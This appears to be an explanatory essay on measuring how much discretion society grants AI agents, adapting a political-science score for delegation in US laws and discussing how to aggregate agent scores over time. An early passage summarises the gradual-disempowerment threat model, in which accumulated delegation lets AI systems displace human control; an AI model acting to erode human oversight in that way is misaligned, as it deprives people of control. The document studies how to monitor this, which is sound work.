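# Measuring how much discretion society gives to AI agents over time

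## The question and the discretion score

AI agents are AI systems with tools that let them take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. A person or firm that uses an agent leaves some decisions to it and keeps others. Legislatures do something similar when they write part of a policy into law and leave the rest to the executive branch, and political scientists have developed a way to score how much discretion each law gives. To track discretion across a society's AI agents, researchers could give each agent in use a comparable score, combine the scores into one figure, and repeat the process every month or year. The results would show whether the society leaves more to the judgment of AI agents than it used to, and how fast that is changing.

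The main reason for wanting such a line is the worry that individual decisions to delegate to AI could add up to a loss of human control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. On its account, firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind firms that give it up, so each manager has a good reason to delegate. As the human role shrinks, so does the leverage people have had because institutions could not run without them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise describes humanity's loss of control as a build-up of local, often rational delegations. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms in two such scenarios, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. But *Gradual Disempowerment* itself calls for measurement,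 for instance of the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, and those figures would be just as useful to sceptics.

### Agents, deployments and principals

A deployment is one agent that a person or organisation has set up for a purpose, with its instructions, tools and limits. The same AI model can be used in thousands of deployments. One firm may let it rewrite any file in the codebase, while another only lets it look up the status of an order. So it makes sense to score the deployment rather than the model.

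The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The term comes from the law of agency and fits software imperfectly. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the legal definition, under which both sides consent to the relationship and the agent must act for the principal's benefit. Software does not consent, but an AI agent still acts for another party within limits which that party sets.

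Government agencies are arguably a closer parallel than human employees or lawyers. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) points out that agencies know more about their fields than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and that they may drift from their original goals. People who delegate to a capable AI system face both problems.

### The score for a law

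Discretion is what a delegate may decide by its own judgment, within the constraints placed on it. It can be a small part of what the delegate does. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) gives an example. If Congress had written a limit of one part per million for airborne benzene into the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Secretary of Labor would have had a standard to enforce but very little to decide. An AI agent told to file each invoice under its sender's name likewise has work to do but little to decide.

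Epstein and O'Halloran score a law in two steps. They take the summary of the law in *Congressional Quarterly*, a publication that covers Congress, and count the major provisions it lists. The fraction of those provisions that give discretionary authority to the executive branch is the delegation ratio, r. They then go down a list of fourteen types of constraint and note which ones the law contains at least once. The list includes spending limits, expiry dates, reporting duties, public hearings, a right of appeal and a veto for Congress. The fraction of the list that applies is the constraint ratio, f. The discretion score is then

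d = r − r·f = r(1 − f)

They picture discretion as what remains in a cup after delegation fills it part of the way and constraints pour out a fraction of the contents.

Multiplying f by r before subtracting keeps d between 0 and 1 and puts both parts in the same units. If r were subtracted directly from f, a law that delegates a fifth of its provisions and carries half of the constraints would score 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, but discretion cannot be negative. The multiplication assumes that every constraint limits every delegated provision equally, although a spending limit in one part of an act may have nothing to do with the powers in another.

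For example, 24 of the 59 major provisions in the Trade Agreements Act of 1979 delegate authority to the executive branch, so r = 24/59, or 0.41. The act contains seven of the fourteen constraint types, so f = 0.5. Its discretion score is 0.41 × (1 − 0.5), or about 0.205, which is slightly above the average of 0.18 for the 257 major laws in Epstein and O'Halloran's sample. The law that made Martin Luther King Jr.'s birthday a public holiday scores 0, and the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 scores 0.51.

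Very different laws can have nearly the same score. A law that delegated all of its provisions, but under eleven of the fourteen constraints, would score 0.21. A reader who sees only d cannot tell whether Congress delegated little or delegated a lot under many constraints, which is a reason to publish r and f next to it.

Epstein and O'Halloran built the score to test a complaint that Congress was giving officials more and more power with few constraints. The average score for each year trended downward over the postwar decades. People who worry about AI agents, and people who think the worry is overblown, would like to be able to run the same kind of test.

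### The score for an agent

The formula can be used for more than laws. For example, a hypothetical agent orders supplies for a dental clinic, which is the principal. The clinic's manager lists the 20 decisions that ordering involves. The agent makes 12 of them, including when to reorder gloves, how many boxes to buy and which approved supplier to use. Staff make the other eight, such as whether to open an account with a new supplier or buy equipment. So r = 12/20 = 0.6.

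For the constraints, the manager uses a list of ten types, adapted from the fourteen for laws.

| Constraint type | Counterpart in the list for laws | Does it apply to the clinic's agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on spending | Spending limits | Yes, $500 an order |
| Expiry date for the agent's authority | Time limits | No |
| Approval by a person before an action takes effect | Approval by Congress, the President or another agency | No |
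| Power to cancel an action afterwards | Legislative veto | Yes, within 24 hours |
| Regular reports | Reporting requirements | Yes, weekly |
| Duty to consult someone first | Consultation requirements | No |
| Complaint route for people affected | Appeals procedures | No |
| Fixed procedure | Rulemaking requirements | Yes, compare three prices |
| Outside audit | Direct oversight | No |
| Goods or people off limits | Exemptions | Yes, no medicines |

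Five of the ten apply, so f = 0.5 and d = 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3. This score can't be compared with the trade act's, even though both lie between 0 and 1, because two scores are comparable only if their lists match, and these come from different lists. So the clinic doesn't necessarily give its agent 1.5 times as much discretion as Congress gave the executive branch in the trade act.

### Which decisions and which constraints

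Someone therefore has to write the lists. Epstein and O'Halloran could rely on the editors of *Congressional Quarterly*, who had already picked out the major provisions of each law for their own purposes, but AI deployments have no such editors. Even with that help, Epstein and O'Halloran acknowledge in *Data and Postwar Trends* (2009, first printed in 1999), a chapter of their book *Delegating Powers*, that their index relies to some extent on individual judgment, and they describe the coding rules they devised to limit this.

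The score depends a good deal on which decisions and constraint types are listed. Suppose the clinic's manager also counts 20 small decisions, such as how to word an email to a supplier or which price list to open first, and leaves all of them to the agent. The agent can do nothing new, but r rises from 12/20 to 32/40 and d from 0.3 to 0.4. If the manager instead adds five constraint types that do not apply to the agent, f drops to 5/15 and d also rises to 0.4.

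One remedy is to count only important decisions. Epstein and O'Halloran draw policy as a pyramid, with the question of who receives Social Security at the top and the question of when to mail the cheques at the bottom, but their formula gives every major provision equal weight, wherever it sits in the pyramid. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a proposal for disclosure by leading AI developers, concentrates on two kinds of decision in AI research: which questions and experiments to pursue, and whether to give the go-ahead. A short list of important decisions like this seems a better start than a log of everything an agent does. However, this list is suited to research labs. The clinic would need a different one, and a whole society would need many lists, all drawn up to a common standard.

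Coders also need a rule for human approval. Suppose a staff member must now approve each of the agent's twelve decisions. One coder might conclude that the clinic has not delegated them at all, which makes r and d both 0. Another might treat them as delegated under one more constraint, which makes f = 0.6 and d = 0.24. Epstein and O'Halloran's list of constraints includes required approval, which suggests the second rule. Either rule is workable, but coders must all use the same one, and applying both would count the same safeguard twice.

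Approval may also mean little in practice. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* calls for companies to disclose how they keep staff from rubber-stamping what agents propose. If a reviewer approves everything unread, the agent's granted discretion (what it may formally decide) looks small, but its exercised discretion (what it decides in practice) is large. The formula measures only granted discretion. It also doesn't account for how tight a constraint is, so a $500 cap and a $5 million cap each count as one constraint.

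The count leaves out some of AI's influence. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) uses the word "delegation" for cases in which people adopt an AI system's recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking. Someone who sells shares on a chatbot's advice has delegated in that sense, but a series about agents would exclude the case because the chatbot took no action.

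### From single scores to a society-wide figure

Adding up the scores could produce a total, an average or a share. The total is the sum of discretion over all deployments, each weighted by, for example, its stakes or economic value. The average is that sum divided by the sum of the weights. The share is the weighted sum as a fraction of all decisions, human and AI. Deploying many small, tightly limited agents would raise the total but lower the average. Epstein and O'Halloran's yearly series is an average. The worry about disempowerment is mostly about the share, because it concerns how much is left to people. The share is probably also the hardest to obtain, since it requires counting human decisions as well.

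As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published any of these for a whole society using scored deployments. In June 2026, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno judged that there was too little evidence to say how widespread delegation to AI is, and wrote that research on human–AI interaction still lacked a long-term view of whole populations.

At least two projects do offer a single number. Bureau of AI's *The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (2026) gives a monthly score that goes from 0 in November 2022 to 40.5 in October 2026, where 100 would mean that AI is effectively in charge. It combines twelve public measures using chosen weights and subtracts points for AI rules in force. Among its inputs are the number of code changes that AI agents open on GitHub (1.9 million in October), the proportion of US businesses that use AI, and large technology companies' capital spending. These inputs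 measure activity, adoption and spending rather than discretion. The count of code changes would be the same whether a person approved each one or the agents approved their own. The mix of measures has also changed over time. The index made its second-largest monthly jump, 3.5 points, in January 2025, when it first included data from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many AI models.

*Delegation Curve*, a project listed on Svelte Themes, comes closer. It aims to give a single score for the percentage of consequential decisions that AI makes across nine domains, including hiring, credit and medical diagnostics. However, it builds this score from scores for each domain, and some domains, such as algorithmic trading, relied on automated decisions long before there were AI agents.

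Other work measures parts of this. The website *Tracking AI Influence*, inspired by the gradual disempowerment argument, collects separate indicators. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) uses two language models to rate 18,796 work tasks and weights the results by employment in 146 countries. It estimates that 35.2 percent of the world's task time is at least partly delegable to agents and 2.5 percent is fully delegable. The ratings cover what is technically feasible, regardless of what employers do or the law allows, so the estimates are a ceiling on delegation at one date. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring discretion itself, using millions of interactions to study how much autonomy people grant. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks whether people collaborate with its Claude models or delegate to them. Both Anthropic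 sources cover a single provider.

The newest piece, *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026), examines when business customers of the payments company Ramp use AI, measured in tokens, the units of text that models process. Sunday's share of weekly use fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card payments. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. That may well be right, but a reader commented under the post that a company's customers send most of their requests on weekdays, so an agent that closed every ticket with no person involved would be quiet on Sundays too. Telling the two cases apart would require a record of who started each run and who acted on the result.

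## The postwar series for US federal laws

Researchers who study delegation by Congress have an advantage because Congress publishes every law it passes. Epstein and O'Halloran scored 257 important laws from 1947 to 1992 and plotted the average score for each year. Their plot is probably the closest existing model for a yearly series on AI agents, so it matters how they made it and how far its year-to-year changes can be trusted.

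### The sample

The laws come from a list that the political scientist David Mayhew compiled for his book *Divided We Govern*. Mayhew wanted to know whether the federal government passes fewer important laws when different parties control the presidency and Congress, and he found little difference. His list had 267 entries for 1947 to 1990. Epstein and O'Halloran added the important laws of 1991 and 1992, then removed treaties, constitutional amendments and laws that *Congressional Quarterly* had summarised too briefly to code. That left 257 laws, between five and six a year.

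The laws on Mayhew's list are a small part of what Congress passed in those years. Epstein and O'Halloran justify using the list on the grounds that Mayhew had a method for identifying important laws. The choice also fits the complaint they were testing, since minor laws, such as those that rename post offices, have no bearing on that complaint. And because Mayhew compiled the list to answer a different question, it is hard to accuse Epstein and O'Halloran of picking laws that suited their theory.

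### The average law

Their 1999 article gives these figures for the whole sample:

| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major provisions in a law | 45.0 | 66.6 | 1 | 674 |
| Provisions that delegate | 11.5 | 17.5 | 0 | 187 |
| Delegation ratio, r | 0.284 | 0.206 | 0 | 1 |
| Constraint ratio, f | 0.310 | 0.188 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Discretion score, d | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0 | 1 |

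The 1997 manuscript of their book has slightly higher means, 0.29 for the delegation ratio and 0.19 for discretion. In either version, the average law left officials some real choice in a little over a quarter of its provisions and contained four or five of the fourteen types of constraint. The most common type, found in 79 percent of laws, was a rule about how the agency must make its own rules. Reporting duties appeared in 55 percent, and only 7 percent arranged for an outside body to review the agency's work.

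Twenty-five of the laws scored zero and only nine scored above 0.5. Most of the zeros are laws about taxes, benefits or wages. *Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) gives the example of a 1973 law that raised Social Security benefits by exactly 11 percent, which left officials no say in the amount. The Internal Revenue Code of 1954 also scored zero, although it had 71 major provisions. The high scores are mostly in defence, the environment, health and social policy. Epstein and O'Halloran explain the pattern by legislators' wish for re-election. Tax breaks win legislators support, so Congress keeps tax policy for itself. Legislators get little credit for safe airlines but a lot of blame for a crash, so Congress leaves airline safety to experts.

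The mean discretion score is lower than the two ratios alone would suggest. A law with exactly the average delegation ratio and the average constraint ratio would score 0.284 × (1 − 0.310) = 0.196, but the mean score is 0.183. This is because laws that delegate more also tend to carry more types of constraint. In symbols,

mean(d) = mean(r) × (1 − mean(f)) − cov(r, f)

where cov(r, f) is the covariance of the two ratios, which is positive when they tend to rise together. The published figures imply a covariance of about 0.013, or a correlation of about 0.33. So anyone who took the average delegation to AI agents from one survey and the average constraints on them from another could not simply multiply the two. They would need both numbers for each deployment.

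These means also weight every law equally, regardless of length. Laws averaged 11.5 delegating provisions out of 45.0, or 25.6 percent, but the average of the individual laws' ratios is 28.4 percent because longer laws tended to delegate a smaller fraction of their provisions.

### The trend and its causes

According to the 1997 manuscript, average discretion stayed near the overall mean from 1947 to 1960. It rose to 25.5 percent in the 1960s, when Congress set up many new federal programmes in health, education and welfare. It returned to near the mean in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s. The trend line for the whole period slopes down.

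Epstein and O'Halloran think this shape explains why scholars of different generations disagreed. Theodore Lowi, looking at the late 1960s, feared that Congress would delegate more and more with little control. Morris Fiorina, writing in the late 1970s, had less cause for worry, and by the late 1980s other political scientists were describing delegation as carefully limited. Each view was a fair reading of the preceding years. A series on AI agents that covered only two or three years would risk the same kind of mistake.

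The average fell over the period because the constraint ratio, f, rose while the delegation ratio, r, stayed roughly flat. For example, if r stays at 0.28 and f rises from 0.2 to 0.4, d falls from 0.22 to 0.17, even though officials have a say in the same share of provisions.

Epstein and O'Halloran think that government took on more work, and more complicated work, while the number of legislators stayed the same. Members of Congress could not watch everything, so they wrote laws that brought in interest groups, the courts and other parts of the executive branch to help. Laws also grew longer, so a lower average does not show that officials had less to decide in total.

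*Delegating Powers* opens with the closing of military bases, a good example of delegation under many constraints. In 1988 Congress wanted to save money by closing bases, but no member wanted to lose the one in their own district, so Congress let a commission choose. The commission made most of the important decisions, but within limits that Congress had set with some care. No more than half of its staff could be former Defense Department employees, and each closure had to pay for itself within six years. The secretary of defense had to accept or reject the whole list, and Congress then had 45 working days to vote it down. The commission recommended closing 86 bases, and a motion to reject the list failed by a wide margin in the House.

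Party politics probably also explains part of the trend. In Epstein and O'Halloran's regressions, discretion is about 0.04 lower under divided government, when the president's party does not control both chambers of Congress. That is more than a fifth of the average score. One party held the presidency and both chambers from 1961 to 1968, and government was divided from 1981 to 1992, which roughly matches the periods of high and low discretion. But the 1960s average is about 0.07 above the overall mean, so divided government cannot explain the whole pattern.

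A less interesting cause is the length of the laws. The constraint ratio counts a type of constraint if it appears anywhere in a law, and a longer law has more places for it to appear. Suppose that every provision has a 1 percent chance of carrying, say, a duty to consult. The chance that a law with n provisions contains that duty at least once is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 18 percent for a law with 20 provisions and 55 percent for one with 80. If all fourteen types behaved like this, d would drop from 0.82r to 0.45r as laws went from 20 provisions to 80, although each provision would be no more constrained than before. Some of the rise in constraints may therefore be an effect of longer laws. To find out how much, coders would have to record which provisions each constraint applies to. Coders of AI deployments should do this from the start, since instructions and permission settings can get longer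 too.

The yearly average also depends on the mix of laws passed. Suppose that tax laws always score 0.05 and environmental laws always score 0.35. A year with equal numbers of each averages 0.20, while a year with three tax laws for every environmental law averages 0.125, even though Congress has not changed how it writes either kind. Bolton and Thrower (2015) warn in *The Constraining Power of the Purse* that different kinds of law may pass under different political conditions, which makes comparisons over time in this series unreliable. Epstein and O'Halloran's regressions include some measures of how complex each subject is, which gives the finding about divided government some protection, but the yearly averages have no such adjustment.

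### Years with few laws

The series includes so few laws that a single one can determine a year's average. Mayhew's list has one law for 1953, the Submerged Lands Act, which concerned the seabed near the coast. Epstein and O'Halloran coded it as delegating nothing, so the average for 1953 is zero.

The sample has four laws for 1969. One of them amended the military draft, had a single major provision and scored 1.00, the highest score possible. The other three average 17.7 percent, which is close to the mean for the whole period. With the draft law included, the average is

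(3 × 0.177 + 1.00) / 4 = 0.38

or more than double. A reader of the plot would see one of the highest points of the postwar decades, and it would be there because of one provision in one law. If the other three laws had 45 major provisions each and the average counted provisions instead of laws, the figure for 1969 would be about 18 percent.

The spread of the scores shows roughly how much movement could be chance. If each year's laws were random draws from the same pool, with the standard deviation of 0.16 that Epstein and O'Halloran report, the average of n laws would typically differ from the pool's average by about 0.16/√n. That is 0.08 for a year with four laws, about 0.07 for a year with five or six, and 0.02 for a decade with 56. The 1960s average is roughly 0.07 above the overall mean, so it is probably more than chance, but a jump from one year to the next may well be chance.

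A society-wide series on AI agents could draw on far more cases, so its main line need not jump around like this. The problem would return when someone broke the figures down, for instance to agents used by hospitals in one region in one month. Printing the number of scored deployments next to each point would help.

### Counting laws that delegate at all

A simpler method is to ask whether each law delegates anything. In *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?*, Clouser McCann and Shipan (2021) did this for significant laws from 1947 to 2016, using text searches and a database of agencies' regulatory activity. They found that more than 99 percent of the laws delegate to agencies and that the number of agencies receiving authority in each law has increased over time.

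Epstein and O'Halloran's figures imply a lower proportion, about 90 percent, since 25 of their 257 laws delegated nothing. This is partly because they worked from summaries of the major provisions, which can easily omit small powers. For example, the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act, which banned cigarette advertising on television and fixed the exact words of the warning on packets, scored zero. But the text of the act also let the Federal Trade Commission make rules about cigarette advertising from July 1971 if it told Congress first, which is enough to qualify as delegation in a yes/no count.

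Even if both teams had read the same texts, their results could have moved in different directions. A law counts as a yes whether it gives officials one minor power or a hundred major ones. Once nearly every law is a yes, the proportion can hardly rise, however much more Congress delegates. It would also not fall if Congress kept delegating in every law but added constraints, as Epstein and O'Halloran think it did.

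The growing number of agencies is consistent with either a rise or a fall in discretion. Congress could divide twelve powers among six agencies instead of two, and r would not change. If the law also required the six to consult one another, f would go up and d would go down. But Congress could also have involved more agencies because it was delegating more powers.

So Clouser McCann and Shipan neither confirm nor contradict the downward trend. Their data also run 24 years beyond Epstein and O'Halloran's, which end too early to show whether average discretion kept falling after 1992. For AI agents, a survey that asked firms whether their agents decide anything on their own would probably soon reach the same ceiling and then be of little use for tracking change.

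### What the scores leave out

The series has been criticized for its scores as well as its small number of laws. Bolton and Thrower compared some of the scores with the text of the laws, including the Revenue and Expenditure Control Act of 1968, which scored zero. The act capped the number of civilian federal employees at its June 1966 level. It also let the director of the Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, decide in effect which agencies grew and which shrank, because he could move vacant posts between them whenever he thought it necessary or appropriate and write the regulations for doing so.

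They found the opposite error in a 1961 law that provided $500 million for development projects in Latin America. It scored 1.00, which means full delegation and no constraints, but the law limited the interest rates on loans made with the money. That limit would not count on Epstein and O'Halloran's list, which Bolton and Thrower describe as focused on procedures. In its report, a Senate committee also asked for an account of the loans every six months, and reporting duties are on the list. Counting that duty would make f = 1/14 and lower the score only to 0.93. The missing delegation in the 1968 act seems a worse error, because a score of zero leaves it out completely.

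If the summaries missed powers and constraints at the same rate every year, the level of the series would be wrong but the trend might still be about right. A change in the editors' habits would be a bigger problem. If *Congressional Quarterly* had begun to describe reporting duties more fully in the 1970s, for example, constraints would seem to grow even if Congress was writing the same kinds of laws as before.

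Bolton and Thrower also object that the constraint ratio counts types of constraint rather than instances, so a law with a hundred time limits has a lower ratio than a law with one time limit and one reporting duty. They conclude that the series probably understates how much Congress constrains officials. That may be true of individual laws, but the ratio can also overstate constraint, because the formula treats every constraint as applying to the whole law.

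Another gap is that no law can score below zero. A law that only takes powers away from an agency can score no lower than 0, the same score as a law that creates a public holiday. A series that scored AI agents only when someone first set them up would have the same gap. If a bank later withdrew its agent's power to approve loans, the series would not record the change.

Bolton and Thrower propose a measure that can go down as well as up. For each agency and each year from 1980 to 2013, they divide the new spending authority Congress gave the agency by the number of pages about it in the appropriations committee's report, since those pages mostly contain instructions about the money. More dollars per page means more discretion, and the typical figure is about $134 million a page. Because Congress funds agencies every year, Bolton and Thrower can compare an agency with itself over time, which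 avoids much of the trouble with the mix of laws. Dollars and pages are also easier to code than provisions, and the coders agreed very closely, with a correlation of 0.98.

Bolton and Thrower's results support Epstein and O'Halloran on one point. Agencies had about 16 percent less discretion when the president's opponents controlled the chamber that wrote the report. However, agencies with more money tend to score higher on dollars per page, because a budget that is 1 percent larger goes with a report that is only about 0.4 percent longer. This is a problem for a measure of judgment, since a large budget may leave little to decide if most of it goes on fixed payments. Bolton and Thrower exclude most spending of that kind, such as Medicare, but the same problem would arise with AI agents, since one that pays millions of dollars in invoices by a fixed rule decides almost nothing.

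Researchers can also study every law instead of a sample. For *If We Build It, Will They Legislate?*, Walters and Ash (2023) assembled all the laws passed by US state legislatures. They tested whether legislators delegate less after a state's highest court enforces the nondelegation doctrine, the rule against handing lawmaking power to others. On some measures legislators did, but the effect was small, with the court decisions explaining about 1.5 percent of the variation in delegation. The study also found some evidence that legislators delegated more through vague wording after such decisions.

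This suggests that better coverage alone would not settle the matter. A legislature can give officials less explicit authority and still leave them more to interpret, and a count of explicit grants would show only the decline. *Delegating Powers* gives the example of the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required industries to use the "best available" technology to reduce emissions and left the Environmental Protection Agency to define "best". Instructions to AI agents are often as loose. An agent told to find the best supplier has a lot to decide, even if its list of permissions is short.

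### Authority already in force

Epstein and O'Halloran score each law once, in the year it passed, so the series describes new laws, not all the authority that officials hold at a given time. The clearest example is 1953, which scores zero even though officials still had plenty to decide under powers that earlier Congresses had given them.

Counts of the authority agencies already hold look very different from counts of the handful of new laws added each year. Pacific Legal Foundation's *A database to track the administrative state like never before* describes a project that found more than 56,000 delegations across the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal agencies' rules. The project classes 37 percent of them as general grants of power. The foundation campaigns against broad delegation, and the percentage depends on where it draws the line between general and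 specific grants. Its *Statutory Delegations and Detailed Instructions* (2025) also selects laws by use. It starts from the major regulations that agencies issued in two separate years and assesses how detailed the laws behind them are. This kind of sample can include an old law that agencies still rely on, whereas Epstein and O'Halloran would count that law only in the year it passed.

Courts can change how much discretion officials have without any new law. During the COVID-19 pandemic, as Walters and Ash recount, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an existing statute to stop landlords from evicting tenants. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck the ban down, ruling that the decision belonged to Congress. The ruling left the agency with less discretion than it had believed it had, but a series based on new laws would not have changed. Similarly, a series that scored only new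 deployments of AI agents would not change if a company tightened the rules for the thousand agents it already had.

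## Adding scores into a total, an average or a share

Average discretion in major US laws fell over the postwar decades, but the laws also grew longer, so Congress may still have left officials more to decide in total. Epstein and O'Halloran's figures allow a rough check. The average law in their sample had 45 major provisions and a discretion score of about 0.19, which gives 45 × 0.19, or about 8.6, units of discretion. One unit is a provision that Congress leaves entirely to officials, with no constraints. In the 102nd Congress (1991 to 1992), the average law had 77 major provisions. If its score were 0.15, somewhat below the postwar average, it would have contained 77 × 0.15, or about 11.6, units. The total per law would then have risen by about a third while the average score fell by about a fifth.

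Both products are probably a little too high, because longer laws tended to delegate authority in a smaller fraction of their provisions. Even so, two people looking at the same laws could honestly disagree about whether Congress was delegating more.

### Three formulas

Let dᵢ be the discretion score of deployment i and wᵢ its weight. The simplest weight is the number of tasks that the agent carries out in a year. Then

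total = Σ wᵢdᵢ

average = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ

share = Σ wᵢdᵢ / D

where D is the number of tasks in the whole society, whether people or agents do them. If the weights are in decisions or dollars, D has to be in decisions or dollars too.

The total measures how much judgment people have handed to agents altogether. A regulator could use it to decide how many inspectors to hire, since ten thousand tightly limited agents can be more work to inspect than ten loosely limited ones. The average measures how much freedom people give an agent on a typical task, so it helps show whether firms are getting more careful or more relaxed. The share measures the fraction of a society's decisions that is left to AI agents.

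The share also equals the average multiplied by the fraction of all tasks that agents carry out:

share = average × (Σ wᵢ / D)

The share can rise because people loosen the limits on their agents or because agents spread to more work. An average score of 0.3 can grow only a little more than threefold, since no score exceeds 1, but a fraction of work that starts at 1 percent can grow a hundredfold. So if agents become common, their spread will probably affect the share more than any change in how tightly people limit them.

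### A worked example

Suppose an online retailer uses agents for two kinds of work, writing code and making payments. Each task gets the score of the deployment that carries it out.

| Kind of task | Year 1: tasks × score | Year 1: units | Year 2: tasks × score | Year 2: units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 900 × 0.30 | 270 | 5,000 × 0.25 | 1,250 |
| Payments | 100 × 0.50 | 50 | 200 × 0.45 | 90 |
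| All | 1,000 × 0.32 | 320 | 5,200 × 0.26 | 1,340 |

The retailer has tightened the limits on both kinds of agent, and the average has fallen from 0.32 to 0.26, but the total it leaves to agents is more than four times as large as before. The share depends on how much other work the retailer does. If staff and agents together carry out 20,000 tasks in each year, the share rises from 1.6 percent to 6.7 percent. If the number of tasks instead grows from 20,000 to 100,000, the share falls to 1.3 percent.

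Between the two years the retailer gave its agents more tasks, coding became a larger part of those tasks, and the scores fell. Changing one thing at a time shows how much each contributed:

- Volume: the number of tasks went up 5.2 times. With the same mix and the same scores, the total would have gone from 320 to 1,664.
- Mix: coding went from 90 to 96 percent of tasks, and coding has the lower score. Year 2's tasks at year 1's scores average (5,000 × 0.30 + 200 × 0.50) / 5,200 = 0.308, so the mix took the average from 0.320 to 0.308.
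- Scores: the lower scores within each kind of task took the average from 0.308 to 0.258.

Multiplying the three effects gives back the growth in the total:

5.2 × (0.308 / 0.320) × (0.258 / 0.308) ≈ 4.19

About four fifths of the fall in the average therefore came from tighter limits. Without this split, a reader could misjudge whether the retailer had tightened or loosened its limits. If the scores had instead risen slightly, to 0.31 for coding and 0.52 for payments, the average for year 2 would have been 0.318, lower than in year 1, even though the retailer would have loosened the limits on both kinds of agent.

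The order of the steps can also matter, though it makes no difference here because both scores fell by 0.05. Suppose the score for payments had instead fallen to 0.25, the same as for coding. Someone who changed the mix first would still attribute a drop of 0.012 to it. Someone who changed the scores first would attribute none of the drop to the mix, because both kinds of task would by then have the same score. Publishers of a series should fix the order in advance or average the results from both orders.

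Economic statisticians have to do something similar with prices. The United Nations' *Chapter 1* introduces a draft of the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for figures such as gross domestic product (GDP). It describes volume measures that value each year's goods at the prices of a reference period. The retailer could likewise count year 2's tasks at year 1's scores, which gives 1,600 units instead of 1,340. The chapter also recommends chain indices, which compare each year with the one before and multiply the results. These would suit AI agents well, since some kinds of work they do today would have no score in a base year a decade ago.

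### Ratings that give only an order

The retailer can add its scores because they come from counts of decisions and constraints. Many published measures of autonomy are ratings from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10, which put agents in order but don't show how far apart the levels are. For example, *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for assessing the risks of agents, rates autonomy on five levels. At level 1 a person approves every action, at level 3 a person reviews combined logs of actions once a day, and at level 5 nobody reviews individual actions. Level 5 clearly leaves more to the agent than level 3, but the descriptions give no reason to treat the step from 1 to 3 as the same size as the step from 3 to 5.

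Averaging ratings can mislead when the levels only rank agents by how much discretion they have. Suppose a firm has two agents at level 3, and a year later one is at level 1 and the other at level 5. The average rating is 3 in both years. If levels 1, 3 and 5 stand for discretion of 0, 0.2 and 1, average discretion has risen from 0.2 to 0.5. If they stand for 0, 0.8 and 1, it has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5. Both sets of amounts keep the levels in the same order, so we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the firm's agents have more discretion than before.

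In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, its Claude model rated tool calls, which are single uses of a tool such as editing a file, for autonomy from 1 to 10. The researchers then averaged the ratings for each cluster of similar actions. Calls that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7, and calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 3.2. The researchers gave Claude no rigid criteria for each level and treat the ratings as comparative indicators. The trading agents therefore probably act more independently than the agents retrieving records, but the ratings don't show that they have 2.4 times as much autonomy.

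Some scales also combine several things in one number. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for describing agents, includes a five-level scale adapted from one for self-driving cars. Level 1 is a single automated task, level 2 is a range of tasks, and level 5 is every task without oversight. An agent can therefore move up because it does more kinds of work or because people watch it less. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a five-point autonomy scale on which 1, the lowest rating, means the agent did not complete its task. An agent that had complete freedom but failed would get a 1, so a rising average might show only that agents had become more competent.

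One remedy is to count deployments at or above a threshold, which requires only the order of the scores. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) does something similar for the stakes of 177,436 tools that agents can use. He uses a ranking of occupations from 0 to 100 by how much the decisions made in them matter, and calls a tool high-stakes if it supports an occupation ranked above 75. He can then count high-stakes tools without assuming that a ranking of 80 is twice as serious as a ranking of 40.

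However, the result depends on where the threshold is. In the firm with two agents, the proportion at level 5 rises from none to half, while the proportion at level 3 or above falls from all to half. It is therefore better to publish the proportion at or above every level. If all of these proportions rise, average discretion has risen too, however much discretion each level stands for. If some rise and others fall, whether the average has risen depends on those amounts.

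Another remedy is to anchor the ratings. Researchers could take a few hundred deployments that already have ratings, calculate the full score d for each, and use the average score at each level as that level's amount. They could then use ratings alone for all other deployments. They would need to check the anchors every year, because people may come to call an agent "supervised" under conditions they would once have called full autonomy. If an AI model does the rating, a new version may also rate the same deployment differently.

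*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, uses no ratings. It divides one count of events during a task by another to get an "initiative rate", then combines this with a measure of who controls the decisions, with both scaled from 0 to 1. The result is closer to a measure of the discretion agents exercise than of the discretion they are granted. Using counts doesn't fully solve the problem with ratings, because a score of 0.4 is twice a score of 0.2 only if the counted events matter about equally.

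### New grants and authority in force

A series on AI agents could cover only new deployments, as Epstein and O'Halloran's covers only new laws, or it could measure all the authority that agents hold on a given date. National accounts keep track of both kinds of figure. They have a balance sheet for the start of each period and another for the end, and the flows recorded in between account for the whole difference. For agents, this would be

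closing stock = opening stock + new grants − withdrawals ± changes to existing grants

Suppose a country starts the year with 1,000 deployments that have an average score of 0.30. If each deployment counts once, the opening stock is 300 units. During the year, firms set up 400 new deployments at 0.20, which adds 80 units, and shut down 100 at 0.30, which removes 30. They also loosen the limits on 500 existing agents, raising each score by 0.10, which adds 50. The closing stock is 300 + 80 − 30 + 50 = 400 units.

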